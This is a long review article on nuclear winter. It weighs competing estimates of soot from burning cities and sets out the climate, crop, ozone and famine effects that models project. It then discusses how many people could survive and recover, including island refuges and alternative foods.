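The new simulations did not close the gap. With 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, about 5% of the soot reached the upper atmosphere. With 720 kilograms, more than almost any real city district contains, the fire became a firestorm with winds of nearly 180 metres per second, but still only about 6% of the soot rose that high, or 1.5 Tg from 100 explosions. The team said these figures should be 10 to 100 times lower, since real fires do not turn all their carbon into soot.

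The heavy-fuel fire had 72 times as much fuel as the original but produced only about six times as much soot because it lacked oxygen. Critics suspect that the unburned fuel would have caught fire if the simulation had run longer.

The missing heat from clouds is a more serious problem. In a comment on *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, Mike Hinge, who has reviewed the research, points to later work by Tarshish and Romps (2022), who found that moist plumes rise much higher than dry ones and that a firestorm can send soot into the stratosphere if relative humidity is about 50% or more. They wrote that dry simulations "should not be used to investigate firestorm plume lofting", and named the Los Alamos study as an example. Its 6% is therefore probably too low for a firestorm in moist air.

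### Does a firestorm form?

A second weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, then studied the same 100 bombs in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman and colleagues, 2020). The researchers simulated smoke plumes for different amounts of burned fuel, without trying to predict how much would burn. When 10 kilograms per square metre burned, weather quickly removed the soot and the global climate did not change. When 160 kilograms per square metre burned in each of 100 simultaneous fires, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth's surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

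The heavier figure is close to the 156 kilograms that a German fire chief reported for Hamburg, where Allied bombing caused a firestorm in 1943. But this study does not confirm the estimate of 5 Tg, because Wagman and colleagues chose that amount of soot to match earlier papers. Their plume model also left out the removal of soot by rain as the smoke rose. They assumed that all 100 fires would resemble those at Hiroshima and Hamburg, which they called a worst case.

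Under research criteria dating from 1965, a firestorm requires at least 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings on fire at once, wind slower than 3.6 metres per second, and a fire covering at least 1.3 square kilometres. A nuclear weapon can easily set fire to an area that large. The average American city has too little fuel, at 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre, but industrial districts average 44 and dense centres have more.

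Even the fuel threshold is uncertain. It comes from an estimate of the fuel in Hiroshima, but the Los Alamos team's estimate is two and a half times as high, at 100 kilograms per square metre. The National Academies committee knew of no climate study that had applied the criteria. Most studies have assumed that every detonation starts a mass fire, which the committee considers unlikely.

A fire that does not become a firestorm may become a conflagration, which has a front that moves with the wind. Researchers used to think that smoke from conflagrations stayed low. The committee notes that some wildfires of this type have put smoke directly into the stratosphere, and that sunlight can lift smoke there from the upper troposphere. The danger would therefore be smaller without a firestorm, but it would still exist.

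### From 180 Tg to less than 1

Naval Gazing's author tried to correct Toon and colleagues' 2008 estimate one factor at a time. He argued that they had:

- assumed too many warheads (divide the soot by 1.5)
- placed them where they would burn the most, ignoring military value (divide by 2)
- taken Hiroshima as typical, although the fire at Nagasaki burned only a quarter of the area (divide by 2)
- ignored the possibility that modern cities burn less easily than those of the 1940s (divide by 1 to 2)
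- assumed that burned area grows in proportion to yield (divide by 2 to 3)
- sent 80% of the soot into the stratosphere instead of 6 to 20% (divide by 4 to 13)

Together, these reduce the estimate by a factor of 48 to 468. Using the middle of each range gives a factor of 191, which reduces 180 Tg to 0.94 Tg.

Naval Gazing's correction for burned area is mistaken because it is based on 400-kiloton warheads, while Toon and colleagues assumed 100-kiloton ones. For 100-kiloton warheads, the same reasoning gives a correction of 1.5 to 1.9, which lowers the total from 191 to about 130. If real warheads are larger than 100 kilotons, each would burn a larger area than Toon and colleagues assumed, and the soot estimate should go up.

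David Denkenberger disputed several other corrections. He argues that American suburbs are still mostly wood and that people have far more floor space than they did in the 1940s. If air were perfectly transparent, the area a bomb's heat can ignite would grow in direct proportion to yield, and he thinks the real relationship is close to that. He also argues that using fewer warheads would not reduce the soot proportionally, because attackers would still hit the places with the most fuel. His median estimate for a full-scale war is about 30 Tg, assuming roughly even odds that a given city fire becomes a firestorm.

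The blogger replied that planners would have little reason to bomb suburbs, and that he would not trust the models until someone had tested them on real fires. His point about targeting is reasonable, given how few warheads the National Academies committee places near cities. But his result depends mainly on the Los Alamos figure for how much soot rises. Without the correction based on that figure, his other corrections divide the estimate by 22.5, leaving 8 Tg.

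*A non alarmist model of nuclear winter* is similarly sensitive to its lower limit. It uses 0.0044 Tg and 5 Tg as the ends of a plausible range for smoke from a war between India and Pakistan, and concludes that most large nuclear wars would cause little cooling. Raising the lower end to 0.5 Tg changes the results radically. Hinge objects that blending the low and high estimates makes little sense, because a city either has a firestorm or does not. He guesses that a war between Russia and NATO would produce 20 to 50 Tg, from roughly 200 to 750 firestorms.

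### Evidence from real fires

Only two cities have been attacked with nuclear weapons. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki, where the terrain is hilly and the bomb missed its aim point, did not. The Los Alamos team estimates that Hiroshima produced 0.02 Tg of soot. A hundred such fires would produce 2 Tg, about a third of what Toon and Robock assumed for their 100 bombs, although modern cities may contain more fuel.

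American bombers also burned dozens of Japanese cities in 1945. Robock looked for a drop in temperature or sunlight afterwards and found no clear drop. Naval Gazing counts this against the theory. The lack of a clear drop is weak evidence either way, because any cooling would have been small compared with normal variation.

The oil wells that Iraqi forces set on fire in Kuwait in 1991 released about 8 Tg of soot, by Naval Gazing's figures, and had no noticeable effect on the global climate. Wildfires around the world emit 2 to 4 Tg every year. Producing a lot of soot is therefore not enough to change the climate. But Kuwait is a poor guide to what a burning city would do, because the wells were separate small fires, the largest giving off about 2 gigawatts of heat. A firestorm could be a thousand times as powerful. Plume height grows with roughly the fourth root of a fire's power, so the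 smoke from such a firestorm would rise five to six times as high.

Two more recent wildfires did send smoke into the stratosphere, where researchers observed sunlight heating it and lifting it higher. This supports one essential part of the theory. However, smoke from the 2017 Canadian fires lasted about eight months, 40% less time than a model had predicted.

The Australian fires of 2019–20 put up to 0.9 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, but only 2.5% of that was soot. Naval Gazing calculates that at most about 2% of the soot from these fires got that high, but it uses an old, high estimate of how much soot burning wood produces. At the measured rate for temperate forests, about 0.55 grams per kilogram, the 400 Tg of wood that burned would have produced only 0.22 Tg of soot, of which between 5 and 10% would have reached the stratosphere. Since the fires burned for months and only the fiercest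 could have sent smoke so high, those must have sent up a larger share of their soot.

City smoke might also rise more easily than forest smoke, because it contains more soot and so the sun heats it more. Measurements of burning buildings show over four times as much soot as organic carbon, whereas forest fires give off mostly organic carbon.

The amount of smoke also affects what share of it rises high into the stratosphere. Cheung and colleagues simulated soot injected near the stratosphere's lower boundary and measured how much rose above about 15 km, where it lasts longest. An injection of 12 Tg put at most 2 Tg above that height at any one time, while 24 Tg put up to 5.2 Tg there, more than two and a half times as much. Over two-thirds of the soot never got that high, and weather removed it within a year. They started the fires in January, when the northern sun is weak, so a summer war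 might send up more.

This evidence makes 150 Tg look like an extreme case for today's arsenals. It would require thousands of warheads to hit separate urban areas, the fires to produce soot at a high rate, and rain to remove very little of it. Estimates below 1 Tg are also poorly supported, because they rely on simulations that leave out the heat released as clouds form. A war that set several hundred cities on fire could plausibly produce tens of teragrams if firestorms were common, and far less if they were rare.

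### Do the findings follow the funding?

Ross argues that institutional interests have shaped this research. University scientists and civilian agencies have generally found that nuclear war would severely disrupt the climate, while scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore have played this down. If smoke from a successful first strike would ruin the attacker too, there is less reason to be able to launch one, which weakens part of the case for the laboratories' work. Ross also complains that the weapons scientists, who have far greater resources than their civilian colleagues, do not collaborate with them.

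The blogger who writes Naval Gazing makes the opposite accusation, and thinks an anti-nuclear agenda has driven the work of Turco, Toon and Robock. Most of the alarming papers have at least one of the three as an author.

Neither accusation shows which number is wrong. Ross accepts that criticism of the civilian scientists is often legitimate and that neither side is politically neutral. The results also fit the pattern less well than he suggests. Livermore scientists found that soot would reach the stratosphere if enough fuel burned, and when Los Alamos scientists started with the same soot as their opponents, they got the same cooling.

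Better measurements could settle much of the dispute. The National Academies committee called for maps of the fuel in cities, field measurements of what urban fires emit, and fire models that include moisture and rain. It also wanted researchers to test a range of smoke heights and amounts instead of assuming a single value for each.

A United Nations scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war is due to deliver the next major assessment in 2027. It will cover physical and social consequences at local, regional and planetary scale. The UN last studied the environmental effects of nuclear war in 1988.

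## How cold and how hungry would the world become?

Once soot is in the stratosphere, its effects on the climate are easier to predict than the fires that put it there. The National Academies committee called scientists' ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust", but thought scientists understood fires, ecosystems and human societies much less well. This section therefore takes the amount of soot as given and describes the effects it would have.

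### Why the soot stays up for years

In most simulations, the soot starts roughly 9 to 14 km up and rises as the sun heats it. In the most severe case simulated in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019), some of the soot rose to about 80 km. There is no rain at such heights to wash it out, and fine particles fall very slowly. Surface cooling also weakens the circulation that normally carries air through the stratosphere and back down, so the soot stays up longer.

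The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo left about 35 Tg of sulphate particles in the stratosphere, but they lasted only about a year. Unlike soot, sulphate mostly reflects sunlight instead of absorbing it, so it does not heat the air enough to lift itself.

Soot particles stick together over time, and the larger clumps fall faster. Modellers measure how long soot lasts by the time it takes for the amount in the air to drop to 37% of its starting level. For 150 Tg of soot, this took 4.6 years in a 2007 model that kept the particles at a fixed size, and 3.5 years in Coupe and colleagues' model, which let them clump. After ten years, 19 Tg remained in the air in the older model and less than 2 Tg in the newer one. Mills and colleagues got 8.7 years for 5 Tg in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), but they also kept the particles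 at a fixed size.

### Cold, darkness and drought

The table gives the largest changes in the global average. The 5 Tg figures come from *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, and the 16 to 36 Tg figures come from a 2019 study by Toon, Bardeen and colleagues of a larger war between India and Pakistan. The 50 Tg figures are approximate. They are based on the finding in *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) that 50 Tg had about half the effect of 150 Tg.

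| Soot | Greatest global cooling | Greatest fall in rain and snow |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 1.25 °C | about 10% |
| 16–36 Tg | 2–5 °C | 15–30% |
| 50 Tg | about 4 °C | about 25% |
| 150 Tg | about 9 °C | 47–58% |

For comparison, the world was about 5 °C colder than now during the last ice age. Sunlight at the surface falls by about 6% over farmland with 5 Tg and by 20 to 35% worldwide with 16 to 36 Tg. With 150 Tg, it falls by 60 to 70% for the first six months.

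Cooling in some regions would be far from these averages, because land cools much more than ocean and most of the land is in the north. *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues, 2026) simulated a war near the Ukraine-Russia border. The northern hemisphere cooled by only about 1 °C in the first year, but Russia cooled by 5 °C and the United States by 4 °C, and rainfall dropped by about 40% across mid-latitude croplands. The effects lasted about six years, according to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*.

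Coupe and colleagues' 150 Tg simulation produces a true nuclear winter, with frost in midsummer. The war begins on 15 May, and Iowa drops below freezing within a week. Over the next two years, its nightly minimum rises above freezing only once. In the second summer, average temperatures are below freezing as far south as northern Texas, and much of North America and Eurasia is at least 20 °C colder than normal. The growing season, measured as consecutive days without frost, shrinks to under 50 days in most of eastern Europe and under 25 in all of Russia. In China, only the south-east stays above freezing in summer.

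The tropics avoid the worst frost but lose much of their rain. The Asian summer monsoon fails for at least seven years. Rain increases in some deserts, including parts of the Sahara and Australia. Nights in Iowa and Ukraine warm to about 5 °C in the third summer, and sunlight returns to normal after about ten years. The oceans take longer to recover, so up to 15 years after the war the world is still 0.5 to 1 °C colder than it was before.

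Even the 150 Tg case is far milder than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, which put tens of thousands of teragrams of soot into the air. That soot cut sunlight to well under 1% of normal, the level at which photosynthesis in the ocean largely stops. In the nuclear case, sunlight falls below 5% of normal only in parts of the polar regions in the first summer. Plants elsewhere would have enough light to grow if they were warm and wet enough.

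### How far the models agree

Only two comprehensive climate models had simulated the 150 Tg war when Coupe and colleagues published. The models differed in resolution, in how they treated soot particles and in how strongly the soot absorbed sunlight, but their global temperatures a year after the war were within 0.2 °C of each other. This is good evidence that the cooling does not depend on the details of one model. It is a weaker check on the researchers' shared assumptions, because Alan Robock worked on both studies and both started with the same amount of soot in the same places.

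Several groups have also simulated 5 Tg and found similar cooling, including the sceptical team at Los Alamos. For amounts in between, the disagreement is much larger. Cheung and colleagues used a Canadian model that nobody had applied to nuclear war before:

| Soot | First two months | First northern summer | Years 6 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Tg | −0.39 °C | +0.36 °C | −0.17 °C |
| 24 Tg | −0.60 °C | −0.10 °C | −0.62 °C |

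Toon, Bardeen and colleagues had found 2 to 5 °C of cooling for similar amounts of soot. In the Canadian model, 12 Tg even briefly warmed the world, because much of the soot stayed low enough to radiate heat down to the ground. The warming was strongest in dry places such as Tibet, so it would not have helped farmers much.

Most of the gap probably comes from how much soot stays high in the atmosphere. The Canadian model lost most of its soot within a year, whereas earlier studies lost less than a third in that time, so it makes sense that its cooling from 24 Tg was closer to that of the 5 Tg war. Besides the January start, the model's coarse representation of the stratosphere may have contributed to the faster loss. The model became unstable with more than about 40 Tg, so it cannot simulate the 150 Tg case.

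The models therefore give similar results for very large amounts of soot, which block so much light that the details hardly matter. A full-scale war today would more plausibly produce tens of teragrams, and the resulting cooling could be anything from under 1 °C to about 5 °C. The National Academies committee wants research groups to run the same scenarios through many models, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

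### The famine study

The best-known estimate of deaths from nuclear winter comes from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and colleagues. They linked three models. A climate model calculated temperature, rain and sunlight for six amounts of soot. A crop model used these results to calculate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and the growth of grass for grazing. A fisheries model calculated the wild fish catch from sea temperature and plankton growth.

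Xia and colleagues applied the average change in the four crops to all other crops. They then used United Nations food statistics for 2010 to calculate how many calories each country would have if all international food trade stopped. They counted food in the second year because they assumed people would eat all the stored food in the first.

They also considered three ways people might treat their livestock. People could keep farming animals as before, give up livestock after the first year and eat half the grain that had fed them, or eat half the grain and feed the rest to animals. The table uses the last option, which gave the fewest deaths.

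| Soot | Warheads on cities | Direct deaths | Change in world food supply | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kt | 27 million | +14% | 0.26 billion |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kt | 52 million | −6% | 0.93 billion |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kt | 97 million | −17% | 1.43 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kt | 127 million | −28% | 2.08 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kt | 164 million | −37% | 2.51 billion |
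| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kt | 360 million | −77% | 5.34 billion |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. The last is a war between the United States and Russia in which warheads also hit cities in China, Japan and western Europe. The final column shows the number of people who would starve by the end of the second year, out of the 6.7 billion who lived in the studied countries in 2010.

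Harvests fall faster than the food supply because people can eat animal feed. Calories from the four crops drop by 7% over the first five years with 5 Tg, by up to 50% with 47 Tg and by about 90% with 150 Tg. Fish decline less than crops, but wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's calories, so they cannot replace the lost crops.

Xia and colleagues' country figures show how unevenly the losses would fall. These are the changes in food supply for the same use of livestock:

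| Country | 5 Tg | 16 Tg | 47 Tg | 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +71% | −1% | −79% | −99% |
| Russia | +25% | −56% | −89% | −99% |
| China | −2% | −41% | −82% | −100% |
| France | +59% | +33% | +11% | −99% |
| United Kingdom | +31% | −13% | −72% | −94% |
| India | −1% | 0% | −18% | −65% |
| Pakistan | −1% | +21% | −16% | −84% |

The United States would gain food in the mildest case because it grows so much grain for animals. In the 47 Tg war between India and Pakistan, soot would reduce the food supply by a far larger share in the United States, Russia and China than in India and Pakistan. These figures exclude bomb damage to farms, roads and ports, which would hurt India and Pakistan most. With 150 Tg of soot, most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people.

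### What "five billion dead" assumes

The headline figure assumes 150 Tg of soot, which looks extreme for today's arsenals. The widely quoted claim that a war between India and Pakistan could kill two billion people also relies on the higher soot cases. The 47 Tg case requires 500 warheads, but the two countries have about 360. The 37 Tg case requires 250 warheads of 100 kilotons each, and that yield is more than twice the largest that Toon, Bardeen and colleagues list as tested. With 250 warheads of 15 kilotons each, the estimated death toll is 930 million.

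In the milder cases, the end of trade matters more than the cold. If trade had stopped in 2010 with no war and normal harvests, the world could have fed only 94.8% of its people, by Xia and colleagues' calculation. That leaves about 350 million without food, which is more than in the 5 Tg war. (The war figure is lower because people eat some of the animal feed.)

If countries shared food equally and wasted none of it, there would be enough for everyone to survive even in the 27 Tg case, and in the 47 Tg case if people also ate all the grain now fed to animals. So up to about 50 Tg, whether billions starved would depend largely on politics. Xia and colleagues think equal sharing is unlikely, noting that more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020 although the world grew plenty of food.

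In the 150 Tg case, everyone would starve if food were shared equally. A 77% cut would leave about 650 kilocalories per person per day, and the study puts the minimum for a body at rest at 1,145. The study calculates the death toll by assuming instead that each country gives as many of its people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day and gives the others nothing. This lowers the estimate, because a real government would probably give some food to people who later died anyway.

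Other assumptions raise the number. Farmers in the model keep planting the same crops in the same places, although they could switch to hardier crops or farm in warmer regions. Nobody rations the stored food, builds greenhouses or produces food without sunlight. Xia and colleagues do not subtract the people killed by the bombs from the population that needs food. They left adaptation to later research and doubted that people could adapt enough by the second year.

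The number is best read as the hunger that would follow if 150 Tg of soot reached the stratosphere and people hardly adapted, not as a forecast of deaths in a nuclear war. It is not an upper limit, because the study leaves out damage to farming from lost fuel, fertiliser and infrastructure. The same 80% share of today's population of over eight billion would be about 6.5 billion people.

Even in this case, about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model would still have enough to eat, so it does not support the idea that nuclear winter alone would starve everyone.

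### Why Australia and New Zealand still had food

Australia is the main exception to the general collapse. When Xia and colleagues simulated a world without trade, wheat supplied almost half of the calories Australians ate. The southern hemisphere cools less than the north, and much of Australia is warmer than is ideal for wheat, so the simulated harvest grew, or fell only slightly. New Zealand also suffered less than most countries.

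This result is less certain than it looks, because the estimate of Australia's food supply depends heavily on how one crop model treats spring wheat. The study also assumes that Australians can still farm and transport food as they do now. Xia and colleagues expect both countries to receive many refugees from Asia and elsewhere.

### A thinner ozone layer

Soot also damages the ozone layer, the part of the stratosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The soot warms the air around it, which speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. Extra water vapour in the stratosphere and chemicals in the smoke make the loss worse.

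A global nuclear war would destroy most of the ozone layer, which would take a decade to recover, according to a 2021 study by Charles Bardeen and colleagues, as summarised in the *Nuclear Effects Reading List* (2022) of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Smoke would at first block ultraviolet light along with other sunlight. As it cleared, ultraviolet light would become extreme for several years, just as farmers were trying to recover from the cold.

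The location of the war may matter as much as its size. *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion* (Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference in Vienna in May, compared two hypothetical wars. A war between India and Pakistan that produced 5 Tg of soot destroyed about 12% of the world's ozone, roughly as much as a war between the United States and Russia that produced 16 Tg. Tropical air rises more strongly, so it carries smoke higher, where the smoke lasts longer and spreads further.

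Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports that ultraviolet light could increase by up to 30% even in the tropics. The headline overstates the damage, since a 12% loss of ozone would thin the layer, not destroy it.

Estimates of ozone loss from 5 Tg of soot vary widely, and researchers evidently agree less about the chemistry than about the cooling. Mills and colleagues found losses of 20 to 50% over populated areas. Another simulation, which included the chlorine and bromine that burning cities would release, produced a global loss of about 40% in the first year. Yook, Solomon and Stone (2026) describe an Arctic ozone hole in *Transient Responses of Northern Hemisphere Wintertime Circulation to Stratospheric Soot Injection*.

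Xia and colleagues' crop model could not include ultraviolet damage. In 2025, researchers at Pennsylvania State University included it in a ten-year simulation of maize, described in Firstpost's *What happens if nuclear war strikes*. Harvests fell by about 7% with 5 Tg of soot and 80% in the largest case, or 87% with ultraviolet damage. The agreement with Xia and colleagues is encouraging because the researchers used a different crop model. The results also suggest that ultraviolet light would make the famine somewhat worse, but that cold and darkness would cause most of the crop losses.

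In 2026, Cheryl Harrison and colleagues published a set of climate and impact results that other researchers can use. More groups should be able to study crops and individual countries without running a climate model themselves, though their work will still depend on the same climate simulations.

### What the models leave out

Modern farms need diesel, fertiliser, pesticides, spare parts and seed, and many countries import most of these. Xia and colleagues assume that trade in food stops but that farmers still get these supplies. They also leave killing frosts and the loss of pollinating insects out of their crop model, and assume that farmers who irrigate never run short of water. Nearly all of these omissions make the results too optimistic.

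Fertiliser may be the most important of the supplies that a nuclear war would interrupt. By common estimates, factory-made nitrogen fertiliser feeds nearly half the world's population. Making it requires natural gas and large industrial plants, many of them in countries that a full-scale war would hit. A country in the southern hemisphere could have a tolerable climate and still lose much of its harvest because it could no longer import fertiliser.

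The political scientist Nick Ritchie examines such failures in NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, published in October 2026. Food, water, energy, trade and finance systems depend on one another. Without power, for example, a city cannot pump water. Companies and governments have also built these systems to be efficient, with little spare capacity. Ritchie argues that even a limited nuclear war could therefore cause failures far from the explosions. Governments would have to deal with these failures all at once, when they might barely be functioning.

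Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, held a meeting in June that led to a collection of papers in November, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) describes the meeting. One speaker warned that ports that seldom freeze could ice over and stop food deliveries, so countries might need more icebreakers. Others expected shortages of medicines, vaccines and medical equipment to last for years. Two presentations covered the Nordic countries, where some models predict that staple crops would fail almost completely for up to five years.

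These arguments are about real weaknesses, but they are much harder to test than a climate model. A shortage could spread from one system to the next, or people could improvise, ration and repair. The National Academies committee thought that people's behavior would strongly affect the outcome, and that nobody can yet calculate it with any precision.

How much broken supply chains would add to the death toll depends on the amount of soot. In the 150 Tg case, frost would already have destroyed nearly all the crops in the United States, Russia and China, so a lack of fertiliser there would hardly matter. Broken supply chains would do more harm in places that could still grow food. After a war with 5 or 16 Tg of soot, the world would otherwise still grow almost enough to feed everyone, but the disruption could cause a famine that killed hundreds of millions.

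## Could some people survive the worst case and recover?

In the famine study's harshest scenario, with 150 Tg of soot, more than a billion people would still have enough to eat. Nuclear war would cause extinction only if something killed all of them too, or left survivors so few and so far apart that their descendants died out.

### How few people could keep humanity going?

The minimum viable population is the smallest group likely to survive and reproduce over many generations. Very small groups tend to die out partly because relatives have children together, which brings out harmful inherited conditions. They are also more vulnerable to bad luck. If a group has only five women of childbearing age, one outbreak of disease could end it.

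Franklin proposed in 1980 that a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to stay adaptable in the long term. Effective size is roughly the number of individuals who contribute genes to the next generation, so the total population usually has to be larger. Some biologists want to double both figures, while others think the original figures are sufficient, according to *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters.

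Estimates for wild species that also allow for bad years and accidents tend to be higher. In *Minimum viable population size*, Traill, Bradshaw and Brook combined 30 years of published estimates for 212 species and found a median of 4,169 individuals. In *Minimum viable population sizes and global extinction risk are unrelated*, Brook, Traill and Bradshaw simulated 1,198 species and found that the median population needed for a 90% chance of lasting a century was 1,377.

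Some of the most detailed work on how many people a population needs to survive is about spaceships, since a crew travelling for centuries would be completely isolated. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year voyage and found that 98 people were enough for every simulated crew to survive, if they followed strict rules about who could have children and when. *HERITAGE* (2017) gives two earlier estimates. The anthropologist John Moore proposed 150 to 180 people for a 200-year voyage, and Cameron Smith proposed 14,000 to 44,000 for five generations, enough to keep the population healthy even after a disaster.

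| Estimate | Minimum number | Share of eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Marin and Beluffi, spaceship crew | 98 | 1 in 82 million |
| Moore, spaceship crew | 150–180 | about 1 in 50 million |
| Brook and colleagues, median species | 1,377 | 1 in 5.8 million |
| Traill and colleagues, median species | 4,169 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| Smith, spaceship crew | 14,000–44,000 | 1 in 570,000 to 1 in 180,000 |

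A war would have to kill more than 99.999% of people to bring the population below even Smith's upper figure. To recover, the survivors would also need to be able to reach one another and include enough people of each sex.

These thresholds are rough guides. Unlike a spaceship crew, starving survivors would not have steady supplies or follow orders. When Marin and Beluffi simulated a crew of 14,000 under fixed birth limits, it still died out after about 1,300 years because people had too few children. But a group can fall below the threshold and recover. About 500 Polynesians are thought to have founded the Māori population of New Zealand. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, a study of Neanderthals, simulated populations with the levels of inbreeding damage seen in modern humans. Only those that started with 50 people, the smallest number tested, risked extinction.

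### Rodriguez's three cases

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez took three levels of destruction as given and judged whether the survivors of each would die out within about a generation.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial deaths | 50% | 90% | 99.99% |
| Survivors | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Example | Pandemic | Nuclear war and nuclear winter | War with nuclear and biological weapons |
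| Damage to infrastructure and climate | None | Severe | Severe |
| Chance of extinction | "exceedingly unlikely" | "very unlikely" | "fairly unlikely" |

Case 2 is the closest to a nuclear war on its own. Case 3 is much worse than any published estimate for nuclear winter.

Rodriguez's argument depends on a grace period in which people live on leftover supplies while they learn to feed themselves. She estimates that supplies would last billions of people a few months to a year, and would last the survivors in Case 2 about a year to a decade. In Case 3 there would be enough for at least 50 years, so the limit would be how soon the food spoiled. She calls these estimates very rough. She assumes that people would eat the food before it spoiled, and she doesn't count livestock.

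Many people already have the skills they would need. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez expects at least a tenth of those who survive to be able to keep farming. Others would find it harder. In the nineteenth century, over 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez found nearly all the knowledge that would have saved them and other lost explorers in a popular survival handbook. Using a skill while hungry is much harder than reading about it, but survivors would also have useful items such as knives, lighters and plastic sheets.

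Rodriguez expects violence to be severe at first. People usually cooperate after disasters, but they also usually expect help. Without that hope, armed groups would seize food and let others starve. She thinks the fighting would mostly stop once the population had fallen enough for the remaining resources to support it, because sharing would then be safer than fighting. For Case 2, her best guess is that between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people would survive this period.

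In Case 3, survivors might be in groups too small to last. If 800,000 people were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have about 1,900 square kilometres, and the nearest other band would be roughly 40 km away. For groups of 100, the distance would be nearer 140 km. Rodriguez thinks the groups would find one another within a generation, helped by roads, rivers, radios and abandoned cities. Oceans and mountains would make this harder, and fear of infection could make groups avoid each other.

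### What the group calculation assumes

Rodriguez then asks how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. If there are *n* groups, each has a chance *p* of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is *pⁿ*. This gives the following results for 800,000 survivors:

| Groups | Chance of extinction if *p* = 99% | Chance of extinction if *p* = 90% |
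|---|---|---|
| 8,000 groups of 100 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 1 in 3,100 | practically zero |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 45% | 1 in 4,600 |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 92% | 43% |

She thinks 99% is much too high for the larger groups. For a group of 100,000, she would say at most 80%, which makes the chance of extinction about 17%.

The results are very sensitive to *p*. If groups of 1,000 had a 99.9% chance of dying out instead of 99%, the chance of extinction would rise from 1 in 3,100 to 45%.

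Whether the groups' fates are independent matters even more. If there is a 1% chance that a single cause, such as a disease, kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 1%, about 30 times the table's figure for 800 groups. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlation would raise the risk, but argues that scattered groups with little contact would rarely face the same disaster.

Her estimates are a first attempt. She spent about an hour on whether groups would find each other, and another on whether they would survive droughts, disease and other natural shocks. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000. The low end is close to the larger estimates of the minimum viable population, but the high end is well above them, because she expects survivors to have practical problems as well as genetic ones.

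### Islands as refuges

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson studied which island nations could get through a nuclear winter. Boyd and Wilson combined Xia and colleagues' crop losses with each country's normal food production, including the food it exports. After 150 Tg of soot, only five of 38 island nations could still produce at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day:

| Country | Kilocalories per person per day | Extra people it could feed |
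|---|---|---|
| Australia | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 2,939 | 231,000 |

These figures are from the first version of the study. The published version updated some of them, but its main conclusions are the same. The five countries could feed about 120 million people, including their own populations. That is thousands of times the largest estimate of the minimum viable population, but Australia accounts for over 90% of the 120 million and might be a target itself.

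The food would help only if people could grow and transport it. New Zealand imports all its refined fuel and has closed its only refinery. Trucks carry nearly all its food, and it also depends on imports for tyres, lubricants and many spare parts. Farmers would also have to adapt to the cold, since a severe nuclear winter could cool the country by up to 5 °C. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* reports that a drop of 3 °C would delay the wheat harvest in Canterbury, in the South Island, by about 40 days, and that grain might not ripen fully further south.

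*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on nuclear winter, pandemics, loss of infrastructure and other global catastrophes, and concludes that no place is resilient to all of them. Australia did best overall, but even it would need trade and international cooperation. The review also describes how frozen ground could damage most drinking-water systems north of 25° latitude, a threat that food studies miss.

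Governments could also build refuges. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (2015), Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra argue that refuges would protect people best if they did not depend on the Earth's surface. These would have to produce food and deal with waste underground or in space. A natural refuge such as an island is much cheaper and can support far more people.

### Food that needs little sunlight

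David Denkenberger, who estimated that a full-scale war would produce about 30 Tg of soot, has also directed the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). Researchers there study foods that people could produce when ordinary crops fail. Each needs different conditions, which Jehn and colleagues summarise:

- **Seaweed** could grow in parts of the Pacific, including off South East Asia and the western coasts of South and Central America, and near some large river deltas.
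- **Fungi grown on wood** would suit heavily forested regions.
- **Protein from microbes that feed on methane** needs specialised factories. Countries with chemical or fermentation industries could build these fastest, particularly if engineers had prepared designs in advance.

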